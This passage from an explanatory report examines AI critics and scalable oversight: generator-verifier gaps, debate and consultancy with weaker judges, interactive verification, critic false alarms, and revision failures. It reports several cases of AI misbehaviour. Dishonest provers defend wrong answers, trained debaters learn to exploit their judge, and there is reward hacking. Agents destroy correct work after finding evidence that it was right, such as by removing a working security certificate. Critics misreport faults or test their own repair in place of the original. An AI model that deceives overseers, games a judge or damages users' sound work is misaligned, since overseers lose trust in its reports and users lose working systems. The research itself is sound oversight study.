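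Averaging a critic's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on wrong ones is more informative, because a critic that approves everything then scores 50 per cent. On this measure GPT-5 scored 86.5 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 70.6. GPT-5's score fell to 70.6 per cent when it had to identify the first wrong step in each solution. The weakest of the 29 critics in the study approved almost everything. Critics that were good at solving hard problems also tended to be good at checking them, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a critic may need some ability to solve problems before it can check them. Aristotle's examiner, who could expose a pretender without knowing the subject, is therefore a poor model for checking solutions of this kind.

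*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested stronger models on more advanced mathematics. It gives each model's scores for writing proofs on two sets of problems, and compares its verdicts on model-written proofs with those of experts. The last column counts a rejection only if the model also gave the right reason and located the error:

| Model | Writing proofs (two sets) | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
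|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5 and 48.9 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 and 40.0 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53.0 and 26.7 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 and 17.8 | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote proofs well but accepted more than three-fifths of the invalid proofs it checked. GPT-5.5 was the best critic, with about 76 per cent of its verdicts correct when valid and invalid proofs are weighted equally. This is higher than its scores for writing proofs, but random guessing would get 50 per cent of the verdicts right and would not produce a proof. These results give little reason to think that checking an advanced proof is much easier than writing one.

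Researchers have begun to collect expert reports on still harder material. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collects 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof, and in total they found 24 errors in 13 of the proofs. A critic that rejected every proof would be right 13 times out of 16, so the test measures whether a critic finds the particular errors that the referees found.

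### What makes a fault hard to find

Many of the faults that critics overlook are omissions. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, approved the olympiad proof that left out 2.1. It also approved a step by Gemini 2.5 Pro that made a general claim but proved it for only one input. Every sentence in such a proof may be true, so a critic can't find the fault by checking each line for false statements and has to work out what the proof should have covered.

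A true conclusion also makes a fault harder to notice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked programmers and models to find the flaws in explanations of why a program did or did not work. A programmer's account of the flaw matched the reference account 60 per cent of the time when the explanation had reached the wrong verdict, but only 26 per cent of the time when it had reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning. Models had the same difficulty. A critic who sees that the verdict is wrong knows there must be a mistake somewhere, but has no such hint when the verdict is right. Some of the mismatches may also have occurred because an explanation had several flaws, any of which a critic could reasonably report.

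Other faults are hard to find because they rarely cause visible errors. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 wrong programs from online programming contests and asked models for an input that would make each one fail. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded for fewer than 9 per cent of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve nearly half of the problems from scratch. Even when the researchers also gave it a correct program, it succeeded only 9.3 per cent of the time.

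This is the clearest case in which finding a fault proved harder than avoiding one, but the researchers had chosen the programs for their subtle faults. They gave priority to programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before a rival contestant broke them, and removed any that random inputs could break. The typical program had passed 17 tests before it failed. A contestant who understands the problem can avoid such a fault without thinking about it, while a critic has to search an enormous number of possible inputs for the few that reveal it. A search program helped to some extent. Given a correct program for comparison, DeepSeek-V3 found counterexamples for 15.1 per cent of the programs by generating random inputs within limits it chose. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Rare failures are still hard to find, although a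 computer can confirm one in seconds once somebody has the right input.

A critic can also lack the necessary knowledge. Recchia and colleagues found that every model they tested did much worse than experts at finding errors in arguments about the grammar of Lojban, an invented language with few speakers. In *Trust but Verify*, the verifier's verdicts were little better than chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult specialist questions. Questioning the prover step by step did not make up for the verifier's lack of subject knowledge.

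Simple facts may involve no steps to question. People can often recognise a name they could not recall, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a similar advantage in language models, but only for facts that appeared with a certain frequency in training. This makes sense, because a model can neither recall nor recognise a fact that never appeared in its training, and can do both if the fact appeared often enough.

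Checking is easy only if someone has already settled what counts as correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models asked to list every acceptable answer leave some out, so a checker built from their list rejects good work. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with programs that AI agents wrote to check solutions. In all 36 configurations, these checkers were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution, often because the agent had added a requirement that was not in the task. Critics that read proofs tend to make the opposite mistake and approve too much, though some have wrongly rejected sound work in geometry.

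The premise therefore holds best when a short piece of evidence can prove the fault, and when the critic can see the reasoning, knows the subject and knows what a correct answer must achieve. Even when a failing program meets all these conditions, its fault can be hard to find. Developers can measure the gap between a model's ability to find faults and its ability to avoid them on their own tasks by giving it the same problems to solve and to check, having experts mark the faults, and counting missed errors and false alarms separately. But even a large gap does not predict whether a judge will benefit from the critic's help.

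## When a critique helps a weaker judge

The third premise is that a judge can use a critique to assess an answer they could not assess alone. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people noticed more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques, which is encouraging. But a judge also has to recognise good answers, and one who believed every objection would reject many of them. Testing the premise therefore requires comparing the same judge's verdicts with and without a critic, on answers already known to be correct or incorrect.

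The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which the proponent argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. In *proposer-critic debate*, a second model reads the answer, decides whether to agree with it, and explains its decision to the judge. The debaters in *AI safety via debate*, by contrast, take opposite sides.

Researchers also need a score that a judge can't raise by always giving the same verdict. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70 per cent, but it catches no errors. One such score is *macro-F1*, the average of two F1 scores that measure how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong answers. The judge that approves everything scores 82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41. The critic in the earlier table of ten answers would score about 70.

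### Hidden and visible evidence

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not read. Judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that this advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too, so the debaters may have helped partly by quoting evidence. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic, and found smaller gains. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate can lower accuracy when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

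Some of these experiments also put consultancy at a disadvantage by assigning the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time, however good the consultant was at the task.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues removed both complications. Their judges always saw the problem and the proposed answer, and the proposer always defended an answer it had reached itself. They used 976 problems from programming contests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. A program can check whether an answer to either kind is correct.

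The same strong model served as proposer and critic in each pairing, with a weaker model as judge. After the proposer had answered and the critic had taken a position, both made two rounds of speeches, and the judge then called the answer correct or incorrect. The table gives the gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1:

| Task | Proposer and critic (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from adding the critic |
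|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5 122B (74%) | Qwen3.5 35B (65%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5 35B (65%) | Qwen3 4B (52%) | −0.2 |

The critic clearly helped the first three judges. The last two results are consistent with no effect, although the experiment could easily have missed a gain of up to three to five points.

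Where the critic helped, it did so mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. The Qwen judge approved a wrong answer on 16.0 per cent of problems after a consultancy but on 8.7 per cent after a debate. The rate fell from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent for Gemini and from 27.7 to 18.5 per cent for Claude. Wrongful rejections hardly changed. This is useful when training models on a judge's verdicts, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to do bad work.

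The proposer's speeches had caused some of the wrongful approvals. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected a right one on 21.0 per cent of puzzles and approved a wrong one on 16.0 per cent. Hearing the proposer's defence cut wrongful rejections to 2.5 per cent but raised wrongful approvals to 27.7 per cent, because a good explanation makes an answer more convincing whether or not it is right. Adding the critic reversed most of the rise in wrongful approvals without reversing the drop in wrongful rejections.

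### A better critic and a judge that checks

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone, and only if the judge checks the critique instead of summarising it.

In all five pairings, the strong model had a generator-verifier gap: it was better at checking answers than at producing them. Yet in two of the pairings the judge gained nothing from the critique. In those two, the critic classified answers no better than the judge did without help. For example, the smaller gpt-oss model made mistakes on 16.7 per cent of problems when it judged the answer alone, while its larger critic made mistakes on 20.3 per cent. So even with a generator-verifier gap, a critic may have nothing to offer a judge that finds faults equally well.

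To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. It noted whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the program or deriving the rule from the examples. The table shows how often judges did so:

| Judge | Answer alone | Answer and critique | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 94% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
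| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61% | 25% | 67% | 53% |

The last two judges checked much less once a critic was present. No person reviewed Claude's classifications, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 67 to 16 per cent is too large to dismiss.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes one success and one failure. In the success, a program had to build a tree of *n* linked points in which the sizes of all the branches added up to *s*. The program rejected only totals below *n* as too small, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge retraced the sample inputs, tried one trivial case and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the true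 minimum, the judge worked it out for itself and tried three points with a total of 3. The minimum for three points is 5, so the program should have refused that input, and the judge rejected the program.

In the failure, a program gave the wrong result when its input was 0, and the critic said so. The gpt-oss judge drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for 0. The program contained no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and approved the program with 99 per cent confidence. The critic had given the judge a witness, but a witness is useful only to a judge that examines it. (The critic had also misstated what the program printed, though it was right that the result was wrong.)

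The two conditions failed in the same pairings, so the study can't show that checking matters in its own right. A judge that copied a better critic's verdict would also have gained. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's, so anyone who trusted the critic could have used its verdict without the judge. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, or wrong in ways the judge can detect. The critics in this study had no reason to mislead anyone, and the programming prompts described the exercise as a collaborative review. The results therefore show that a weak judge can use an honest critic's help, but not that it can resist a dishonest critic.

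### A better judge, more speeches or a second consultant

A stronger judge gains less from the critic. The researchers reran the verdicts for the first programming pairing with the critic's model, Qwen3.5 122B, as the judge. Its macro-F1 after a consultancy was 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the smaller judge, but after a debate both judges scored about 83 or 84. The critic therefore added 3.3 points for the larger judge, compared with 14.0 for the smaller one.

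The judge's prompt also affected the gain from the critic. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to trace an example before deciding. This was meant to make the judge careful, but it also led the smaller Qwen model to reject correct answers after a consultancy. With a simpler prompt, that model's consultancy score rose to 77.4 and the gain from the critic fell to 7.3 points. This is the better estimate of the critic's contribution, because the badly worded prompt had accounted for about half of the original gain. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the gain was 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

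A preliminary experiment on the two Qwen pairings tested whether the judge just benefited from a second model's work. Two consultants separately answered the problem and defended their answers. The larger judge scored 2.1 points higher than with one consultant, which could be chance, and the smaller judge scored 5.6 points lower. Neither result suggests that a second consultant can replace a critic.

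The later speeches added little. On 94 to 99 per cent of problems, judges in the successful pairings reached the same verdict from the answer and the critic's opening statement alone as they did after a full debate. For the first programming pairing, the shorter version cost about 2 cents per problem instead of 6. In theoretical accounts of debate, the exchange is essential because it leads the judge to one claim small enough to check. But these judges could see the whole program or grid, and a critic that had found a fault could name it straight away.

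Some judges may do better without a contest. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step, so that the judge can check how they reached a consensus. Compared with debate, this format improved results by 6.3 per cent on average for the weakest judge but lowered them by 3.7 and 2.8 per cent for stronger ones. The comparison covers one pair of models. The format can also miss a misconception that both models share, because they have no disagreement about it to resolve.

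### How far the results extend

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both logic pairings succeeded and both failures involved programming, so the type of task may explain some of the difference, and the models' general ability may too. The set of logic puzzles was also small, so the gain for Claude could plausibly be anywhere between 6 and 26 points.

A program can mark the tasks used here, but the researchers' long-term interest is in research proposals and experimental plans, which no program can mark. Marking programs can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment with a popular set of programming problems, judges who had seen a debate approved 90 per cent of the answers that failed the tests, compared with only 30 per cent when they saw the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the difference to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One problem asked for a series covering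 a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge agreed, but the test required nine. An automated review flagged faults in 646 of the 1,140 problems. A debate can therefore appear to make a judge less accurate when the mistake is in the tests.

None of the models learned from the verdicts. A proposer that did might get better at persuading the judge rather than at the task. Carro and colleagues mention two later experiments on training. In one, Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training with debate reduced *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing the task as intended. In the other, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

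### People as judges

Every judge in the Elasky study was a model, but the premise also concerns people. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online and asked them about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. Those in the basic debate group then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

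The debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In the consultancy group, participants could question a single model that might be defending either statement. This made them more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The improvement after debate is good evidence that people can use opposing arguments, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker evidence that debate works better. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

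Model judges did not benefit as consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B dropped from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many of the models probably knew the facts already, while the people mostly did not. Gemma's drop shows that debate can also leave a weak judge much less accurate than if it had kept its first answers.

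### A verifier that asks the questions

In *Trust but Verify*, the weaker model, called the verifier, is both critic and judge. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five short subclaims. The verifier can accept the argument, reject it, or challenge the subclaim that seems weakest. If challenged, the prover must defend that subclaim and may change its answer. If the verifier has not accepted after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection. The verifier never has to propose an answer, so the burden of proof stays with the prover.

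One question was about designing a test kit for a retrovirus, whose genes are made of RNA. The prover chose the option of copying the RNA into DNA before sequencing, claiming that this step was necessary. The verifier objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. The prover then claimed only that copying is standard practice in clinical work and kept its answer, which the verifier accepted. The answer was right, but the objection showed that the prover had overstated its argument.

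The system's *coverage* is the share of questions on which it reports an answer, which it does only if the verifier has accepted the prover's original choice. The table gives results for 198 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond:

| Prover and verifier | Coverage | Right among reported answers | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% |
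| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |

These figures come from *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers that uses the public records of the runs. The main text of *Trust but Verify* gives 84.2 per cent accuracy at 77 per cent coverage for what appears to be the same Claude pair, but its appendix matches the records.

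The first two verifiers separated good answers from doubtful ones well. The Gemini verifier added little, because its prover was nearly always right. A simpler method came close to matching the Claude pair. The researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times and reported only unanimous answers. These answers covered 72 per cent of the questions and were right 91.5 per cent of the time. The dialogue's clearest advantage was that it needed about three model calls per question instead of eight.

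On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong answers and 25 per cent of its right ones, so its approval was no reason to trust an answer. A stronger pair did better. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, 59 per cent of the reported answers were right, compared with 31 per cent of the rest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested dishonest provers. They told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question, and Haiku accepted 6.1 per cent of these defences. When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and had been told to keep its defence convincing, Haiku accepted 9.1 per cent, though the difference could be chance. In the ordinary runs, Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, or 15 per cent. This doesn't mean that lies are easier to catch than mistakes, because Sonnet made its honest mistakes on questions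 it found difficult, which Haiku probably found difficult too, whereas it had to lie about the easy questions as well.

### Hearing a critique or asking questions

A verifier that questions the prover has a harder task than a judge that receives a critique, because it has to come up with the right question without a critic to find the fault. The Qwen judge could test the tree-building program properly once the critic had mentioned the true minimum, but its earlier checks give no sign that it would have asked about the minimum unprompted. In preliminary runs, Elasky and colleagues also let a judge question the consultant and found no significant effect on accuracy.

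A verifier who asks questions does not have to trust a critic. Zhang and colleagues work out when this can give a guarantee even against a dishonest prover. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. She has a list of 100 requirements, such as that no speaker appears in two rooms at once, and checks one at random against fixed records. If the schedule breaks any requirement, she has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking a broken one, whatever the prover says. Each check the schedule passes makes a hidden conflict slightly less likely.

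If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90 per cent of the time, she needs more than 300 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5 per cent. Each check also adds a chance that she will fail a good schedule by mistake. Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose any error. For example, a quick random test for errors in multiplying two large tables of numbers exposes a wrong result at least half the time. Five correctly performed tests would miss a wrong result at most once in 32 times.

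A critic who knew the schedule well could save the organiser nearly all of this work by naming the two sessions that clash. The organiser would then have to compare only those two, even if she distrusted the critic. But if the critic reports no clash, she has nothing to compare, and must either trust the critic or go back to random checks.

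## How critics go wrong

Before trusting a critic, it helps to know what kinds of mistake it makes. Take the two earlier programs for finding the largest number in a list: the faulty one, which starts with 0, and the correct one, which starts with the first number on the list. A critic reviewing them can fail in five ways:

- It *misses a fault* if it approves the program that starts with 0.
- It *invents a fault* if it rejects the correct program for skipping the last number, when the program does no such thing.
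- It reaches *the right verdict for the wrong reason* if it rejects the faulty program because of the same imaginary skipped number.
- It raises *a trivial objection* if it rejects the correct program because a variable has an unhelpful name. The complaint may be true, but the program works.
- It *talks the proponent out of a correct answer* if the proponent believes the story about the skipped number, rewrites the program and breaks it.

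A critic can raise a false alarm by inventing a fault or by making a trivial objection. A judge can refute an invented fault, but has to decide whether a trivial objection matters. A critic can also talk a proponent out of a correct answer, but this failure depends on the proponent as well as the critic.

### Mistakes in checking proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* also classifies the mistakes that two critics made on its 888 model-written proofs. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, approved 112 invalid proofs. In 74 of them it missed a reasoning error, such as an unjustified leap or a circular argument. Another 25 were incomplete or referred wrongly to their own earlier steps. Such faults explain only 2 of 94 failures in GPT-5.5's own proofs, so a critic can miss a kind of fault that it rarely commits itself.

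GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them for trivial reasons: it treated conventional omissions, equivalent wording or harmless notation as real errors. A smaller open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but approved 251 invalid ones, so it would rank above GPT-5.5 if only false alarms were counted.

GPT-5.5's strictness did more harm on harder problems. On 91 proofs at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, it accepted 53 per cent of the valid ones, compared with 79 per cent overall. Across the eleven models in the study, those that wrote better proofs at this level rejected more of the invalid proofs but also tended to reject more of the valid ones.

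Even when GPT-5.5 was right to reject a proof, its reason was wrong or incomplete about a quarter of the time, by the scores given earlier. Some of these reasons may have been trivial objections to proofs that happened to be invalid. The experts who marked the proofs separated fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation, because the first mistake in a proof is often not the one that makes it invalid. If a critic stops at the slip, the proponent can correct the notation and return a proof that is still invalid.

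Critics give the right reason far more often when the fault is simple. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models review short Python and Java programs. When the models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanation identified the planted defect 99.5 per cent of the time. Other models judged the explanations and no person checked their judgements, though the judging models had passed a test with deliberately misleading explanations.

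### Invented faults and faulty answer keys

A critic that sees an answer without the reasoning behind it is especially prone to inventing faults. Yue and Qu gave GPT-5.4 hard geometry problems, each shown once with only a right answer and once with only a wrong one. GPT-5.4 rated the right answer higher in 85 of 125 pairs and the wrong answer higher in 14, with 26 ties. But it also rejected about a fifth of the right answers with high confidence.

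Only 78.4 per cent of the critic's confident refutations were sound, so its confidence was a poor guide. It did worst on problems that the proponent had solved in only one of sixteen attempts. On those, it preferred the right answer 35.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Problems that the proponent rarely solves are probably hard for the critic too.

A critic that sees the reasoning can still invent faults. In Yue and Qu's separate audit of full derivations, about 12 per cent of the refutations depended on features of a diagram, such as the order of arcs on a circle, that the written description did not specify. The critic had only the description, so some of those faults may not have existed.

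The answer key can also be wrong, and then a critic that finds a real fault seems to have invented one. When Farrag's models gave only a verdict, they rejected 10.6 per cent of the programs the tests labelled correct. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the disputed programs and found that 79 of the 424 "correct" ones were defective. One was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. Given 7, it returned 6, although 6! is 720, which is not a multiple of 7.

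With the labels corrected, the false-alarm rate fell to 3.7 per cent. This may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched mainly among programs that a model had rejected and could have missed defects in programs that every model approved. Still, about two-thirds of the apparent false alarms turned out to be correct on investigation. Older studies that relied on the same kind of tests probably overstate how often critics invent faults.

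### CriticGPT and later code reviewers

The best-known early critic is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. The programmers described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew what was wrong, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT learned to write the kind of critique they ranked highly.

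The critic model found more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They wrote fewer comments than the model and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63 per cent of cases, according to the paper's abstract. OpenAI's announcement instead reports that raters preferred them to ChatGPT's critiques 63 per cent of the time, so it is unclear which comparison the figure describes, but this doesn't affect the finding about inserted bugs.

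CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a particular real bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and removed the bad ones caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

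McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critiques marked down only 6 per cent of the answers first rated flawless. The comparison is uneven because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and the critiques may have led some raters to treat minor problems as serious.

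All of this code was short, and CriticGPT could not run it or look at the rest of a project. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI reviewer that can do both. They report that these abilities helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms. They also chose to let it miss a few more bugs so that its comments would be right more often, because programmers stop using a reviewer that is often wrong. In their view, even a correct comment about style may be worse than no comment. Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. However, this is a company describing its own product, and a programmer may change code after a comment that was wrong.

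A critic that can run code may still test the wrong program. Farrag gave 300 programs to OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent approved none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews, and in 168 of these it replaced the program with its own repair and ran only that. Even if the repair works, this doesn't show that the original was broken.

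### Prompts that assume a fault

Farrag's study repeated an experiment from Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). One prompt asked only whether a program met its written requirement, while a longer one also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the longer prompt, five older models rejected an average of 60.7 per cent of supposedly correct programs, up from 41.9 per cent with the shorter one. For Farrag's six models, the share rose from 10.6 to 16.0 per cent, based on the uncorrected labels. The longer prompt turned 158 approvals into rejections and only 22 rejections into approvals.

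In about half of the wrongful rejections, Jin and Chen's models alleged an error in the program's logic. In 14 per cent they added a requirement that nobody had stated, and in 13 per cent they alleged a mistake at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to". Programmers do often make boundary mistakes, and Jin and Chen suggest that the models treated this as proof that the program contained one. They had turned a counterconsideration, which only names a possibility, into a rejection. (Some of the alleged faults may have been real, since Farrag found defects in programs from the same collection.)

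*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) offers an explanation. Requiring a model to justify its verdict and then patch the code leads it to treat the code as needing a patch. Like the member of parliament's question about savage cutbacks, "What is wrong with this program?" contains a claim that nobody has defended. A person can reject that claim, but a model has been trained to supply what an instruction asks for. If the required format has a space for the fault but no way to report that there isn't one, the model can comply only by reporting a fault. The earlier prompt at least lets the model answer −1 when no paragraph contains an error.

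However, the longer prompt may also have made the models read more carefully. It raised the false-alarm rate by 5.4 percentage points under the original labels, but by only 2.2 points, from 3.7 to 5.9 per cent, under Farrag's corrected labels. Part of the original increase therefore came from models noticing real defects. The prompt also affected stronger models less. Under the original labels, it added 7.8 points to Claude Haiku 5.5's false-alarm rate and 1.9 points to Claude Opus 5.5's.

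Asking for another review also implies that there is something left to find. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, had Claude Opus 4.6 review the 30 items from the earlier test of fresh sessions, which contained five planted errors each. In one version of the experiment, the reviewer asked the author questions after its first review, read the answers and reviewed the work again:

| Average per item | One review | Two reviews with questions and answers |
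|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 2.64 | 3.03 |
| False alarms | 5.23 | 8.47 |
| Precision | 30% | 20% |

The second review produced about nine new false alarms for every new error it found, and it found no new errors in half of the items. In one program, only one of its seven new objections was genuine. The others included points of style, speculation about speed and hypothetical edge cases. In a pilot, the reviewer also began to criticise the author's answers instead of the work. Song's scoring counts any objection that does not match a planted error as a false alarm, so some of the objections may have been fair. But the same scoring applies to both reviews, so it is unlikely to explain the whole drop in precision.

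### A better proponent and an unchanged critic

A critic's precision falls as the proponent improves, as an earlier example showed. Suppose that a critic catches 80 per cent of wrong answers and objects to 10 per cent of right ones, and that it reviews 1,000 answers:

| | 200 answers are wrong | 20 answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers it objects to | 160 | 16 |
| Right answers it objects to | 80 | 98 |
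| Total objections | 240 | 114 |
| Share of objections that are sound | 67% | 14% |
| Wrong answers it misses | 40 | 4 |

The critic is as skilled in the second column as in the first, but most of its objections are now mistaken because right answers so outnumber wrong ones that even a low false-alarm rate produces more mistaken objections than sound ones. To keep two-thirds of its objections sound, the critic could raise only 8 false alarms on 980 right answers, so its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.8 per cent.

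The critic's objections are still informative. In the second column, 2 per cent of all answers are wrong, compared with 14 per cent of those the critic objects to. An objection is therefore a good reason to check an answer again, but not to discard it. Discarding every answer the critic objects to would be defensible with the weaker proponent, but with the stronger one it would remove 98 right answers along with 16 wrong ones.

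To decide whether it is worth looking again, Trębacz and colleagues take the expected saving from a sound objection, then subtract the effort of checking and the expected damage from a false alarm. Suppose that a sound objection saves an hour, checking any objection takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. Looking again then saves an average of about 23 minutes per objection with the weaker proponent, but loses about 19 with the stronger one.

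Farrag's corrected figures give a realistic case. With the longer prompt, the six models objected to nearly all the faulty programs and to 5.9 per cent of the correct ones. If 30 per cent of submitted programs are faulty, about 12 per cent of the objections will concern correct code. That share rises to 35 per cent if 10 per cent of programs are faulty, and to about 75 per cent if only 2 per cent are.

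These calculations assume that the critic keeps catching the same share of faults. It will probably catch a smaller share, since improving a proponent tends to eliminate its obvious mistakes first, and Saunders and colleagues found that larger models' remaining flaws were harder to find. If the critic caught only half of the 20 wrong answers, 10 of its 108 objections would be sound. Anyone who tested a critic on an earlier proponent should therefore test it again on the current one, using enough right answers to measure a false-alarm rate below one per cent.

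### Right answers lost in revision

If the proponent keeps its correct answer, a false alarm wastes only the judge's time, but proponents often give in. When Farrag's models rejected a program that still counted as correct after the investigation, they usually proposed a repair. Of 121 such repairs, 35 failed the tests or did not run, so accepting those 35 would have replaced working programs with broken ones.

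*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI agents respond when somebody wrongly blames their finished work for a problem. In one task, a manager blames a correctly installed security certificate for a website error and asks the agent to fix it. The agent finds no replacement and recognises that removing the current certificate would disable secure connections. It removes the certificate anyway, and the connections fail.

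Mao and colleagues tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in which the agent faced an accusation of error that it could not check. The worst model damaged correct work in 60 per cent of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it, while stronger ones often did the damage after finding evidence that the work was right. The rates do not carry over directly to critic models, because the accusers were not critic models and the tasks were designed to prevent checking. But the agents could have asked the accuser for evidence, as a proponent may when a critic rejects a claim.

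Models also abandon right answers when nobody has challenged them and a prompt merely asks them to reconsider. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their own answers once, without outside help. Accuracy fell in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Models could lose right answers even when their accuracy rose sharply. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 wrong answers but spoiled 44 of the 230 it had got right, or 19 per cent. Its starting accuracy was only 17 per cent, and Zhang warns that the method of extracting answers can affect such results, so some of the corrections may have changed only the format.

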